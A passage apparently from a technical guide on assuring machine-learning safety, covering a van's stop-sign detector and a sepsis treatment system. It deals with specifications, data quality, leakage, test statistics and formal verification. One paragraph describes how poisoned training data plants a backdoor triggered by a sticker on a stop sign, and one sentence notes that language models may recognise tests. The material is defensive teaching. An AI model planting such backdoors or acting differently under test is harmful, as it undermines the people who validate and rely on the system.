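In the second stage, they require a mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, of at least 0.90. The detector must meet this minimum across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. They list the factors behind the 95% figure but do not show how they calculated it.

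The example illustrates the method, but a developer could easily copy its numbers. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a camera takes nearly 60 frames of a sign in the last 80 metres. In a test with 100 signs and 60 frames of each, the detector would be allowed to miss 300 of the 6,000 frames. If every frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, ten misses in a row would happen about once in ten trillion runs of ten frames. But a detector that never sees five of the signs, and finds the other 95 in every frame, also misses exactly 300 frames. It would pass the test, although a van relying on it alone would drive through one sign in 20, which is 5,000 times the van's limit.

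Misses on the same sign tend to occur together because they often have a lasting cause. Salay and colleagues contrast errors caused by rain, which they treat as independent from frame to frame, with errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface, which persist. A faded stop sign is like the reflective car because it is just as faded in the next frame.

Pooling the frames also hides late detection. If the detector misses one sign in five until the van is 60 metres away, but detects all the others from the start, it again misses only 5% of the frames. The van needs 64 metres to stop on ice, so detecting a sign at 60 metres is too late.

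The limit on false detections has the same flaw. It allows false detections in one per cent of frames, or 360 frames an hour. These might do no harm if they were scattered one at a time, but if the van passes six advertisements an hour and mistakes each for a stop sign for 60 frames, it can make six needless stops an hour without exceeding the limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a better starting point from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. It limits false emergency braking to the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions. If drivers covered 500 billion kilometres a year and had 250,000 such collisions, a system could brake falsely no more than once in two million kilometres.

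### Rewording the requirement

A better requirement counts signs and includes a deadline. Brakes that take 0.3 seconds to respond add about four metres to the van's stopping distance on ice, making 68. A reworded requirement might be:

> The detector shall confirm each stop sign on the planned path before the van is 68 metres from it, by reporting the sign in at least three of five consecutive frames. The failure rate shall be below one sign in 2,000, counting each sign once. Testers shall report the result separately for each listed condition.

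The detector that misses one sign in 20 entirely now fails, and so does the one that detects one in five too late. Testers also need more signs, because 3,000 images of 50 signs provide little evidence about a failure rate of one in 2,000.

The number of frames in such a requirement should follow from how the rest of the vehicle uses them. In one case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car is approaching a stopped car. The tracking software stops tracking the stopped car after nine consecutive frames without a detection, and five more lead to a crash. A run of 14 misses is therefore dangerous in that design, but 14 misses spread over a minute might be harmless.

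SMIRK partly solves this problem by requiring that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector miss no pedestrian in more than one frame. This limits runs of misses, but the requirement still pools sequences from all pedestrians. If each pedestrian contributes the same number of sequences, a detector can pass even if it misses one in every 100 pedestrians in every frame.

Developers can find such loopholes before training a model. Hawkins and colleagues recommend validating requirements through expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. The simulation should include the worst detector that still passes, with all its permitted misses falling on a few signs. If the simulated van drives into the junction, the requirement is wrong.

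### What a single averaged score conceals

Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision is precision averaged over levels of recall from zero to 100%. Mean average precision is the mean of average precision over the types of object, of which there is only one here.

A detector that finds 90% of the signs in the test images, never finds the other 10%, and raises no false alarms scores 0.90. It meets the second-stage requirement but fails the first-stage requirement of 95%. Paterson and colleagues state that developers must show that the chosen score satisfies all the earlier requirements. A score of 0.90 does not guarantee this, so the translation has weakened the requirement.

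The score is also a poor check on location. It counts a detection as correct if the detector's box and the true box overlap enough, often by at least half of their combined area. Suppose the van estimates distance from the size of the box. A box that is 10% too small in both width and height can still overlap by 81%, but it would place a sign 80 metres away about nine metres too far, well over the limit of 1.2 metres.

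The conditions are also open to interpretation. The listed levels form 1,728 combinations, and the requirement does not specify whether the detector must score 0.90 in each combination, in each condition separately or on average. An average could hide a very poor score in dense fog. Paterson and colleagues do plan extra tests of difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

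Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on a single measure can produce a system that passes but behaves in unintended ways. For the van, testers should report missed signs, needless stops and location errors separately, at the confidence setting the van will use. The averaged score is still useful for comparing versions during development.

### Why the AI Clinician was harder

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to the AI Clinician, an experimental system for treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers had much less evidence to draw on than a van's developers, who can measure braking distances and count signs. Experts do not agree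 on the best treatment for sepsis, and no simulator was good enough to explore dangerous doses without risk to patients.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) explain in *Artificial intelligence in health care* why nobody could fully specify the task. Doctors traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but it is becoming clear that no single target suits every patient, and best practice keeps changing. Hospitals cannot record some fluid losses electronically, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. The system's boundary is also hard to define because a clinician makes the final decision. The system adds little if clinicians work out their own answer, but they provide no check on its errors if they accept its advice blindly.

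Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous situations, each involving too much or too little treatment. One was giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour. Clinicians had done this at 53.7% of the 29,089 decision points in the records where blood pressure was below 55 mmHg.

That figure makes it hard to use parity with a competent human as the standard. Either clinicians acted dangerously more than half the time, or the definition also counts sound decisions as unsafe. Festor and colleagues think that clinicians made some of the "unsafe" decisions knowingly, and that the data included some dying patients whose low blood pressure was deliberately left untreated. They acknowledge their choice of situations may appear arbitrary. They also left out known hazards, such as giving rapid infusions of fluid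 to patients with heart failure.

The team then retrained the system with a penalty for the four situations. The retrained system recommended 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the 21,489 that clinicians had made. Because the penalty targeted the same situations that the team counted, the improvement shows that a system can be trained to better meet safety requirements. It is weak evidence that these were the right requirements, since the team did not assess how the decisions affected patients. Still, the team had replaced a vague concern about bad advice with four definitions that other doctors can criticise.

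### Signs of a bad specification

Missing exclusions are the easiest flaw to spot in a specification. A supplier may list the roads and weather in which its van works but not those in which it doesn't. The buyer should ask whether the van can handle snow, roadworks and a police officer directing traffic, and what it does when it meets them.

Thresholds without a derivation are harder to notice, because a precise number looks like the result of a calculation. SMIRK's requirement of 93% accuracy comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team then confirmed that their system could achieve it. That shows the requirement is feasible, but not that 93% is safe enough. SMIRK also has to recognise a pedestrian when a collision is less than four seconds away. This threshold is better justified, because the team checked it against braking distances at different speeds.

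Assumptions without an owner cause trouble later, when they stop being true and nobody is watching. Each one should have a named person and a way to check it. For the van, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The van meets five stop signs an hour | Fleet manager | Monthly counts from the vans' logs |
| One failure to stop in 100 leads to a collision | Developer's safety engineer | Traffic surveys at the junctions |
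| The map catches 99% of the signs that the camera misses | Map supplier | Comparison with the council's roadworks notices |

If the fleet moves to a town where a van meets 20 stop signs an hour, the fleet manager has to report the move, because the limit on missed signs must then be four times stricter.

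## Evidence about the data and the training

Labelled photographs stand in for part of the van's specification, so developers need evidence that the photographs are adequate. Gaps in the data are most dangerous for rare events, which have few examples. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want developers to write requirements for the data before collecting any. They also want a separate report explaining why data that meet these requirements would be good enough to produce a safe model. AMLAS groups the requirements under four properties: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

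### The four properties

Relevance is how well the data match the equipment the model will use and the surroundings it will work in. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues require images like those from the vehicle's camera, showing only signs found on UK roads. Their imagined developers have images from Germany, taken with a different camera. The developers argue that the two cameras perform comparably, and they remove any signs not found on UK roads.

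That check is too narrow. Germans drive on the right, so most signs appear on the opposite side of the picture from where they would in Britain. Mirroring the images would correct the side but reverse the lettering. A "50" sign looks much the same in both countries but means kilometres per hour in Germany and miles per hour in Britain. A better check would be to photograph a few hundred signs on British roads with the van's camera and compare the miss rate with that on the German images.

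Completeness is how much of the operating domain the data cover. Developers check it by sorting the images by condition and looking for empty categories. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a data set with no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning.

Accuracy concerns the labels and measurements. Paterson and colleagues require labellers to draw each box around the whole stop sign, even if leaves hide part of it. If the van estimates distance from the size of the box, boxing only the visible half trains the model to overestimate the distance. Developers can check a random sample of boxes, but rechecking is not enough for some labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

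Balance is how the examples are distributed. Paterson and colleagues ask for equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, Britain's official road rules. In their example, the developers have too few wildlife warnings, so they merge them into one class. This satisfies the requirement, but the detector can no longer tell a deer warning from a toad warning, which is acceptable only if the van responds to both in the same way. Equal counts are not enough, since a set with 1,000 stop signs and 1,000 give-way signs is badly unbalanced if all the stop signs are in sunshine. Hawkins and colleagues give an example of unbalanced data from a model that the AI company DeepMind built to detect acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, although doctors would use it for women too.

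### Covering 1,728 combinations

Of the six features in the stop-sign requirements, three, including rain, have four values each, and the other three have three:

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

Paterson and colleagues require images of every viable combination of features. With only 50 signs in each combination, that could mean 86,400 photographs, many of them in weather that might occur in the town once in ten years. The developers in their example find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. But checking one feature at a time can miss gaps, because a data set may have plenty of rainy images and plenty of dark images but none that are both.

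Since the developer cannot collect data for every combination, it should rank them by risk, considering how often the van will meet each one, how likely the detector is to fail in it, and what would happen if it did. A half-hidden sign at dusk in heavy rain may come up every week in autumn, so it is worth photographing. In dense fog, the owner might do better to keep the vans in the depot. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have gaps but want a written explanation of why each gap is tolerable.

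Covering pairs of conditions takes far fewer images. The six features produce 183 pairs of values, such as heavy rain with low light. Each image contains 15 of these pairs, so about 20 well-chosen combinations can include all 183. *FairSense* (2025), which uses the same method to choose simulations, notes that 12 settings can cover every pair of ten two-valued factors, compared with 1,024 settings for every combination. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure that developers can report:

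pair coverage = pairs of values in the data ÷ all valid pairs of values

A data set with 150 of the 183 pairs has 82% coverage. A related measure compares two data sets. If the vans encounter 120 pairs in their first month and six of those are missing from the training data, the gap is 5%.

Input coverage is one way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate, and NIST, the US standards agency, offers a tool for measuring it. NIST suggests it may be the only way, but *M³-Test* (2026) judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes, because earlier research found that tests can activate more of a neural network without getting better at finding defects. Tests that cover every pair of conditions can also miss dangerous combinations of three, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The developer should add the riskiest of these by hand.

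### Synthetic images

Developers can make synthetic images by altering photographs (adding fog, for example) or by generating whole scenes in a simulator. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) warns that software for making simulated scenes look real may remove a pedestrian or shift a lane boundary. If the label still records the missing pedestrian, the model learns from an error, so people need to compare a sample of the finished images with their labels.

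A synthetic image can look convincing and still be poor evidence. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) studied whether driving models rely on the same parts of a scene in real and synthetic images. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. They treated the changed pixels as a map of what the output depended on, then compared the maps for the real and synthetic versions of the scene.

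The researchers tested ten image generators with three models, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. The realism of the images and the agreement between outputs were at most weakly related to how well the maps of what each model relied on matched. A model could therefore steer correctly in both versions of a scene while relying on lane markings in one and a patch of sky in the other. The maps are noisy and the scenes come from one pair of data sets, so the method is not ready for use as an acceptance test, but the results give developers a reason to ask for more than realistic images and matching outputs.

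Where real images exist, a simpler check is to compare the detector's error rates on real and synthetic images of the same conditions. If it misses 4% of signs in real light rain but only 1% in synthetic light rain, the synthetic heavy rain is probably too easy as well. Developers should also report results on synthetic images separately and, as Hawkins and colleagues advise, record the simulator's settings so that others can repeat the work.

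### How label errors limit the claim

Suppose the claim is that the detector misses at most 0.1% of stop signs, which is ten misses in a test set of 10,000 images, each labelled as showing one sign. If 1% of the labels are wrong, about 100 images show no stop sign, and even a perfect detector will appear to miss about 100 signs. A detector with ten real misses will appear to have about 110, and one with 30 real misses about 130. Subtracting 100 does not reliably recover the real number, because the 1% is itself an estimate. If the number of wrong labels could be anywhere from 80 to 120, either detector could produce either total.

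People can re-examine 110 images in an afternoon, but they also need to check a random sample of the images on which the detector and the label agree. If the labeller and the detector both overlook a faded sign, the test counts no error. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that most label errors in Pascal VOC, a widely used image collection, are objects that nobody marked, especially small ones.

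Label error rates can be well above 1%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. People labelling stop signs should do much better, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including snakes that only specialists can tell apart. But they are still likely to need several passes. Volkov and colleagues trained their annotators and wrote guidelines in advance, but had to keep revising the guidelines as they met toys, drawings and reflections. The van's labellers will have to decide similar cases, such as whether a stop sign in a shop window counts.

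Models can help find label errors but cannot be relied on to correct them. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the trained annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time.

Test sets of difficult cases need the most careful checking, since an image can seem difficult only because its label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that selecting images that models get wrong also selects label errors. It estimates that 47% of the labels in part of one such test set, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong, though this estimate relies on one human annotator and automated judges.

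### Three data sets

AMLAS divides the data into three sets. Developers train and tune models on the development data. They compare the resulting models on the internal test data, and may collect more images if the results are poor. A separate team gathers the verification data and uses them only when the developers consider a model fit for release. Because this team is trying to make the model fail, its images can include far more fog and hidden signs than the van will normally encounter.

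The verification data must stay hidden from the developers. If they learn that the detector missed a sign behind a particular hedge, they can add that photograph to the training data. The detector will then find that sign, but it may be no better at finding signs behind other hedges.

Repeated testing can mislead even if nobody copies an image. Suppose 20 candidate models each have a true miss rate of 1%, and the developer tests them all on the same 1,000 signs. Each will miss ten on average. If their misses are independent, the best of the 20 will typically miss about five, so a developer who selects that model and reports its result will understate the miss rate by about half.

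*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) discloses that its researchers ran development versions of their model on the main test set and four outside data sets, then changed the training in response to the weaknesses they found. They did not record how many versions they tried, so it is hard to judge how much the final scores benefited from this lapse.

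### How leakage shows itself

Leakage is when information from the test data reaches the training. It often happens when developers split related images at random between the training and test sets. The van's camera takes dozens of nearly identical frames of each sign, so a random split would put frames of almost every test sign into the training data too.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured how much test results improve when images from the same patient appear in both the training and test data. Using 3,064 brain scan images from 233 patients, they trained four kinds of network, first keeping each patient's images together and then dividing the images regardless of patient. Ignoring the patient raised balanced accuracy, the average share of each tumour type identified correctly, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points.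 One network's score rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, which cut its apparent error rate by more than two-thirds. The networks' confidence scores also matched their accuracy more closely, so a buyer would have had two misleading reasons to trust them. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an earlier study of brain scans in which the same mistake inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%.

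An unexpectedly high score is therefore a warning. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) describes a leukaemia data set on which the original competitors scored modestly but later studies reported near-perfect results. Leakage between patients may explain part of the difference.

Leakage does not always raise the score. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that 28.8% of the test images in a popular brain scan collection had a near-copy in the training data. When they removed these images, the average score rose slightly. The collection was still unsound, because 95.5% of the test images that the researchers could trace to a patient shared that patient with a training image. The tumour images and the healthy ones also came from different sources, and a simple program that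 read only file properties, such as size and dimensions, could tell them apart with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. The van's developer would risk the same problem by taking all the images with signs from a simulator and all those without signs from real roads.

Vangala and colleagues recommend running such a program on any data set, which takes minutes. They also recommend searching for duplicates, but the search itself needs testing, because one standard method wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in a clean set of chest X-rays.

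The developer should divide the van's images into training and test sets by physical sign or by street, though the right division depends on the claim. If the van will pass the same 300 signs every day, the developer may train on those signs and test on photographs from later days. To support a claim about the next town, the developer must test on signs that were not in the training data.

### What the development log must record

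The log should allow an outsider to reconstruct how the developer built the model. Hawkins and colleagues want it to record the type of model, the software tools, the settings and the reasons for each choice, such as why the developer chose a particular confidence threshold. A separate data log explains how the team collected, cleaned and extended the data. It also records compromises, such as estimating a patient's missing blood pressure from their age.

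The log should also identify the version of the data used for each candidate and list every use of each test set. An assessor should be suspicious of a log with no rejected models, because the developer may have written it afterwards.

### Models whose data nobody can inspect

Many developers start from an existing model. Paterson and colleagues suggest reusing the weights of a network from an autonomous truck, arguing that the driving scenes are similar enough to speed up training without compromising safety. The similarity is a good reason to expect faster training but weak evidence of safety. The truck's camera probably sits higher than the van's, and the network may have trained on images that are now in the van's test set.

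If the supplier will not disclose the data, the developer cannot show that the data have any of the four properties. The developer can still record the exact version of the model, obtain the supplier's description of the data and test the finished detector thoroughly. The test photographs should date from after the supplier finished training, so that the original model cannot have learned from them. Without evidence about the training data, good test results are weaker evidence of how the detector will perform in conditions the photographs don't cover, and the developer should state this open doubt in the assurance case.

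### Tampering, provenance and version control

Dstl warn that an attacker who changes a small amount of training data can plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only in very specific circumstances. For example, an attacker might add a few hundred photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, all labelled as speed limit signs. A detector trained on this data may pass every ordinary test and then fail whenever the attacker puts such a sticker on a real stop sign. Testers are unlikely to find the fault because they do not know what triggers it.

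Developers have to control their data. A provenance record shows where each image came from, who labelled it and how it has changed since. Version control keeps earlier versions and records who approved each change. If the developer discovers a bad batch, these records show which models were trained on it and which version of the data to go back to. Dstl consider ready-made data sets especially valuable if they come with their own assurance case.

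A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so a later change to the file will change the hash. Li and Oluwadare used hashes so that they could detect changes to the lists of images in their training and test sets. But a hash cannot show that the file was sound to begin with. If the stickers were already in the images when the developer downloaded them, the hash will still match.

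## Testing the trained model and proving properties of it

Independent testers first run the finished detector on the verification data and check the overall result, then the result for each slice. Next, they test the detector at the edges of its operating domain, search for failures, and prove what they can about the cases that lie between the tested ones. Finally, they repeat the tests on the van's own computer. The easier steps come first because testers don't need a mathematical proof to reject a detector that misses one sign in 50 on ordinary photographs.

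Under AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues want the developer to provide, as well as good results, an argument that the test data were sufficient and that the test computer was similar enough to the one in the van.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

A detector that finds every sign in a test may still have a miss rate above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a miss is:

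(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np), when p is small

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, a clean result would be even less likely. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, np must be about 3, so:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 needs 3,000 tests without a miss, and a claim of fewer than one in a million needs three million. The van's detector, with its limit of one missed sign in 2,000, needs 6,000. To check the whole van's limit of one in 100,000 directly, testers would have to watch it stop correctly at 300,000 signs in a row, which would take 60,000 hours at five signs an hour.

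The tests must be independent and representative of the van's use. Repeated photographs of one sign count as little more than one test, so error-free results on 3,000 photographs of 50 signs support only a claim that the error rate is below 6%. The detector must also behave the same way in tests as on the road. A similar assumption is doubtful for language models that can recognise a test. The rule uses only test results, though assessors have ways to combine these with other grounds for confidence.

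If the detector misses one sign in n tests, the testers look for the miss rate at which the chance of no more than one miss is 5%. The upper bound on the miss rate rises from 3 ÷ n to 4.74 ÷ n, so after one miss in 3,000 tests they can claim only that the detector misses at most about one sign in 630.

| Misses | 95% upper bound | Signs needed to show fewer than one miss in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 6,000 |
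| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 12,600 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 21,000 |

Testers should decide how many signs to test, and how many misses to allow, before they start. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test of 6,000 signs. That chance rises to 7.6% if the testers are willing to extend the test to 9,500 signs after one miss and pass the detector if it has no more.

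Direct testing becomes impractical for very rare events. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, cite a calculation for an interstate highway with one fatal accident per 662 million km. Demonstrating an improvement on that rate would take about 6.62 billion km of test driving. By the rule of three, about 2 billion km would be enough if no fatal accidents occurred, while the longer distance would allow up to four.

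### Testing each slice

If only 60 of 3,000 clean tests took place on rainy nights, the upper bound on the failure rate for rainy nights is still 5%. Fixing this by running 3,000 tests in each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions from the stop-sign requirements would take 5.2 million signs. One van would need 118 years of non-stop driving to pass that many, plus time spent waiting for the right weather.

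Testers therefore have to choose a few slices, starting with those that carry the most risk. The more slices they test, the more likely it is that at least one passes by luck. If they test 20 slices and the detector is exactly at its limit in all of them, each has a 5% chance of a clean result, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep that chance to no more than 5%, testers can require 99.75% confidence in each slice, which roughly doubles the number of clean tests needed per slice, from 3,000 to 6,000 for a limit of one in 1,000.

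### Hard tests and the rate on the road

The verification data expose faults quickly because they contain a larger share of difficult cases than the van encounters on the road. For the same reason, the failure rate on these data is not the failure rate on the road. In this invented example, half-hidden signs at dusk in heavy rain make up a quarter of the test images but only 1% of the signs the van encounters.

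| Condition | Share of signs on the road | Signs tested | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Rain or dusk | 9% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Half-hidden, dusk, heavy rain | 1% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |

The detector missed 106 of the 20,000 signs, or 0.53%. To estimate the rate on the road, testers multiply each miss rate by that condition's share and add the results:

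0.9 × 0.01% + 0.09 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.038%

That estimate, about one sign in 2,600, is within the limit of one in 2,000, but the test has not shown that the true rate is also within it. With one miss in 10,000, the upper bound for clear days is 0.047%, and using that figure raises the total to 0.072%, above the limit of 0.05%. Although the detector does best on clear days, the testers need more photographs of them because the van meets so many signs in those conditions.

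The shares also need evidence. If half-hidden signs in heavy rain at dusk make up 3% of signs in autumn, the estimate doubles to about 0.078%. Weighting also fails if testers pick the worst examples within a condition, because the 2% would then be too high for that condition. Images found by searching for failures belong in the list of faults to fix, but not in this sum.

### Stress tests and the fog curve

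A stress test of a stop-sign detector should measure whether the vehicle can still stop in time. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculated that a car travelling at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. They ran five widely used detectors on approaches to a stop sign in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The detectors passed only if their average confidence reached a threshold before the car came within its stopping distance of the sign.

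Fog and low sun reduced the detectors' performance most, and performance also dropped when bad weather coincided with a partly hidden sign. The detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs rather than on driving images, so the results are better evidence of which conditions to test than of how well a purpose-built detector would perform.

In their own stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues want to show that the detector spots signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver. They add artificial fog to the test images and plot the detector's mean average precision against the strength of the fog, from 0 to 1. In their curve, which is made up for illustration, the score falls as the fog thickens and drops below the minimum acceptable level at a fog strength of 0.5. They argue that the detector is robust enough if the van would not meet fog that thick in normal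 operation.

The fog comes from a tool described by Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. It mixes every pixel with one fog colour:

new pixel = (1 − strength) × old pixel + strength × fog colour

Fog need not be very thick to reach a strength of 0.5, at which a sign keeps half its contrast. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of it remains. When visibility is 300 metres, a sign has only half its contrast at 68 metres, the distance by which the van must confirm it. When visibility is 100 metres, the sign has 13% of its contrast at that distance, a strength of 0.87. If the detector fails above 0.5, the owner should keep the van off the road whenever visibility is below about 300 metres.

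The curve supports only the claim that the average score on these images stays above its limit up to a strength of 0.5 in this artificial fog. It doesn't show how well human drivers would do, which would require testing them in the same fog. The average could also stay above the limit even if the detector loses a few signs at a strength of 0.2. A more useful curve would show the share of signs that the detector has not confirmed by the deadline.

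Such curves can help developers choose between models. DeepCert compared six models on small images of German speed-limit signs. The model that was most accurate on clear images, at 98.8%, became less accurate than another once the haze level exceeded about 0.7. Separate curves for each speed limit were harder to interpret. The two best models assigned a completely blank image to one of the speed limits, which made that class seem almost immune to haze.

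### How a proof works

A detector that passes at fog strengths of 0.4 and 0.5 might fail at 0.45. Formal verification can rule out such a failure by calculating what the network can do over a whole range of inputs.

Imagine a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1: the redness *r* of a sign's background and the whiteness *w* of its lettering. Its two neurons, *a* and *b*, output zero whenever their sum is negative:

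a = max(0, r + w − 1)

b = max(0, r − w)

score = a − b + 0.3

The network reports a stop sign if the score is above zero. For a sign with *r* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.6, *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.2 and the score is 0.5. The developer wants to prove that the network still reports the sign if each input changes by up to 0.2.

1. Write down the ranges. Redness can be anything from 0.6 to 1.0, and whiteness anything from 0.4 to 0.8.
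2. Pass the ranges through the network. Neuron *a* must lie between 0 and 0.8, and *b* between 0 and 0.6. The score is therefore at least 0 − 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3. This proves nothing, but it is too pessimistic, because *a* reaches 0 only when *r* is 0.6, and *b* reaches 0.6 only when *r* is 1.0.
3. Split the problem according to whether *b* is active. If *r* is at least *w*, then *b* = *r* − *w*, and the score simplifies to 2*w* − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. If *r* is less than *w*, then *b* = 0, and the score is *r* + *w* − 0.7, which is at least 0.3.
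4. Combine the cases. The score is always at least 0.1, so the network reports the sign for every permitted combination of inputs.

If the inputs may change by 0.3, the claim is false. With *r* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.3, the score is −0.1 and the network misses the sign. Engineers call such an input a counterexample, and they can use it to find out what went wrong.

Splitting takes more and more computation because each neuron that could be active or inactive doubles the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could produce about 10³⁰ cases. The general problem is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Verifiers, the programs that do this work, calculate approximate bounds and split only where they have to. On large networks, they often stop without an answer.

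### What verifiers can prove today

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed in July 2026. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, which two developers had written in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, settled 3,108.

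The winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so it is sometimes possible to prove properties of a large network. It did much worse on 45 problems about whether a network would still recognise a traffic sign after small changes to the image's pixels. It found counterexamples to 36 and proved none, even though two of the three networks had scored above 95% on ordinary German signs. It proved 66 of 72 properties of an object detector, but this was a simplified network working on images of 52 by 52 pixels. A high-definition camera produces images with about 770 times as many pixels.

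Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0%, a verifier could also prove that the answer would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. Another network, trained to withstand changes of eight steps, classified 57.2% correctly, and a verifier could also prove that the answer was stable for 35.5%.

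Verifiers can also be wrong. The judges recorded one incorrect answer from the winner and 94 from the verifier that came fourth. On a set of 200 problems about small vision transformers, one entrant reported a proof for every problem, while the winner proved 123. The entrant may be right, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, and the set's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, so false proofs could easily have escaped notice. A developer who relies on a proof should try to confirm it with a second verifier.

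Language models are much harder to verify, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that checking a property of every text up to a given length is infeasible unless the set of inputs has some structure that a verifier can exploit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds for individual attention layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but proving that a whole model behaves safely would require much more.

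### Why a proof about pixels may have little to do with safety

Most proofs about image networks cover small, arbitrary changes to each pixel. These proofs are useful against an attacker who alters images slightly, but weather changes images far more. White fog at a strength of 0.5 brightens a black pixel by about 128 steps, compared with two steps in the competition's example. Verifiers cannot simply allow larger changes because, as Ghalan and colleagues point out, a range wide enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could produce.

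Robustness to pixel changes is a poor guide to robustness in fog. DeepCert compared two networks on the same speed-limit sign. The first withstood pixel changes only a third as large as those the second could withstand, but it tolerated more haze (up to 0.62, against 0.53 for the second).

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a proof of this kind shows how far an input is from one that would change the network's answer, not whether the answer is correct. A detector that reports a stop sign in every image is perfectly robust, but it is wrong about every image that doesn't contain one.

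Some researchers now try to prove properties that matter more on the road. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes in the camera's viewpoint, such as seeing a traffic sign from a different angle. Ghalan and colleagues cover weather and light. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car, then rendered pairs of images from the same positions, one in clear conditions and the other in fog, at night or in low sun. For each pair, a verifier calculated how much the steering could change across every possible blend of the two images. It found conditions in which the networks trained only on clear images failed, without another simulated drive. It also gave preliminary evidence of failures when the conditions were at strengths between those tested.

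On one road, the calculation covered 133 positions. The researchers' comparison with 10¹³³ combinations of ten strengths at each position exaggerates the advantage, because the network steers from one image at a time and testing ten strengths at every position takes only 1,330 images. Unlike those tests, the proof also covers the strengths in between. But it covers blends of images, and an equal blend of day and night looks more like a double exposure than like dusk.

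### Whether the simulator matches the road

Simulation lets testers try a dangerous junction thousands of times without endangering anyone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that the results are only as good as the simulator, while tests on real roads cover few situations and take a long time.

Ghalan and colleagues first tried to produce their fog with a physical formula. It reproduced CARLA's fog fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the pixels of the road area, but they abandoned it because the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. DeepCert's fog, which is simpler because it ignores distance, may have the same problem. Both kinds of fog in the comparison were artificial, so it doesn't show whether CARLA's fog affects a network as real fog does.

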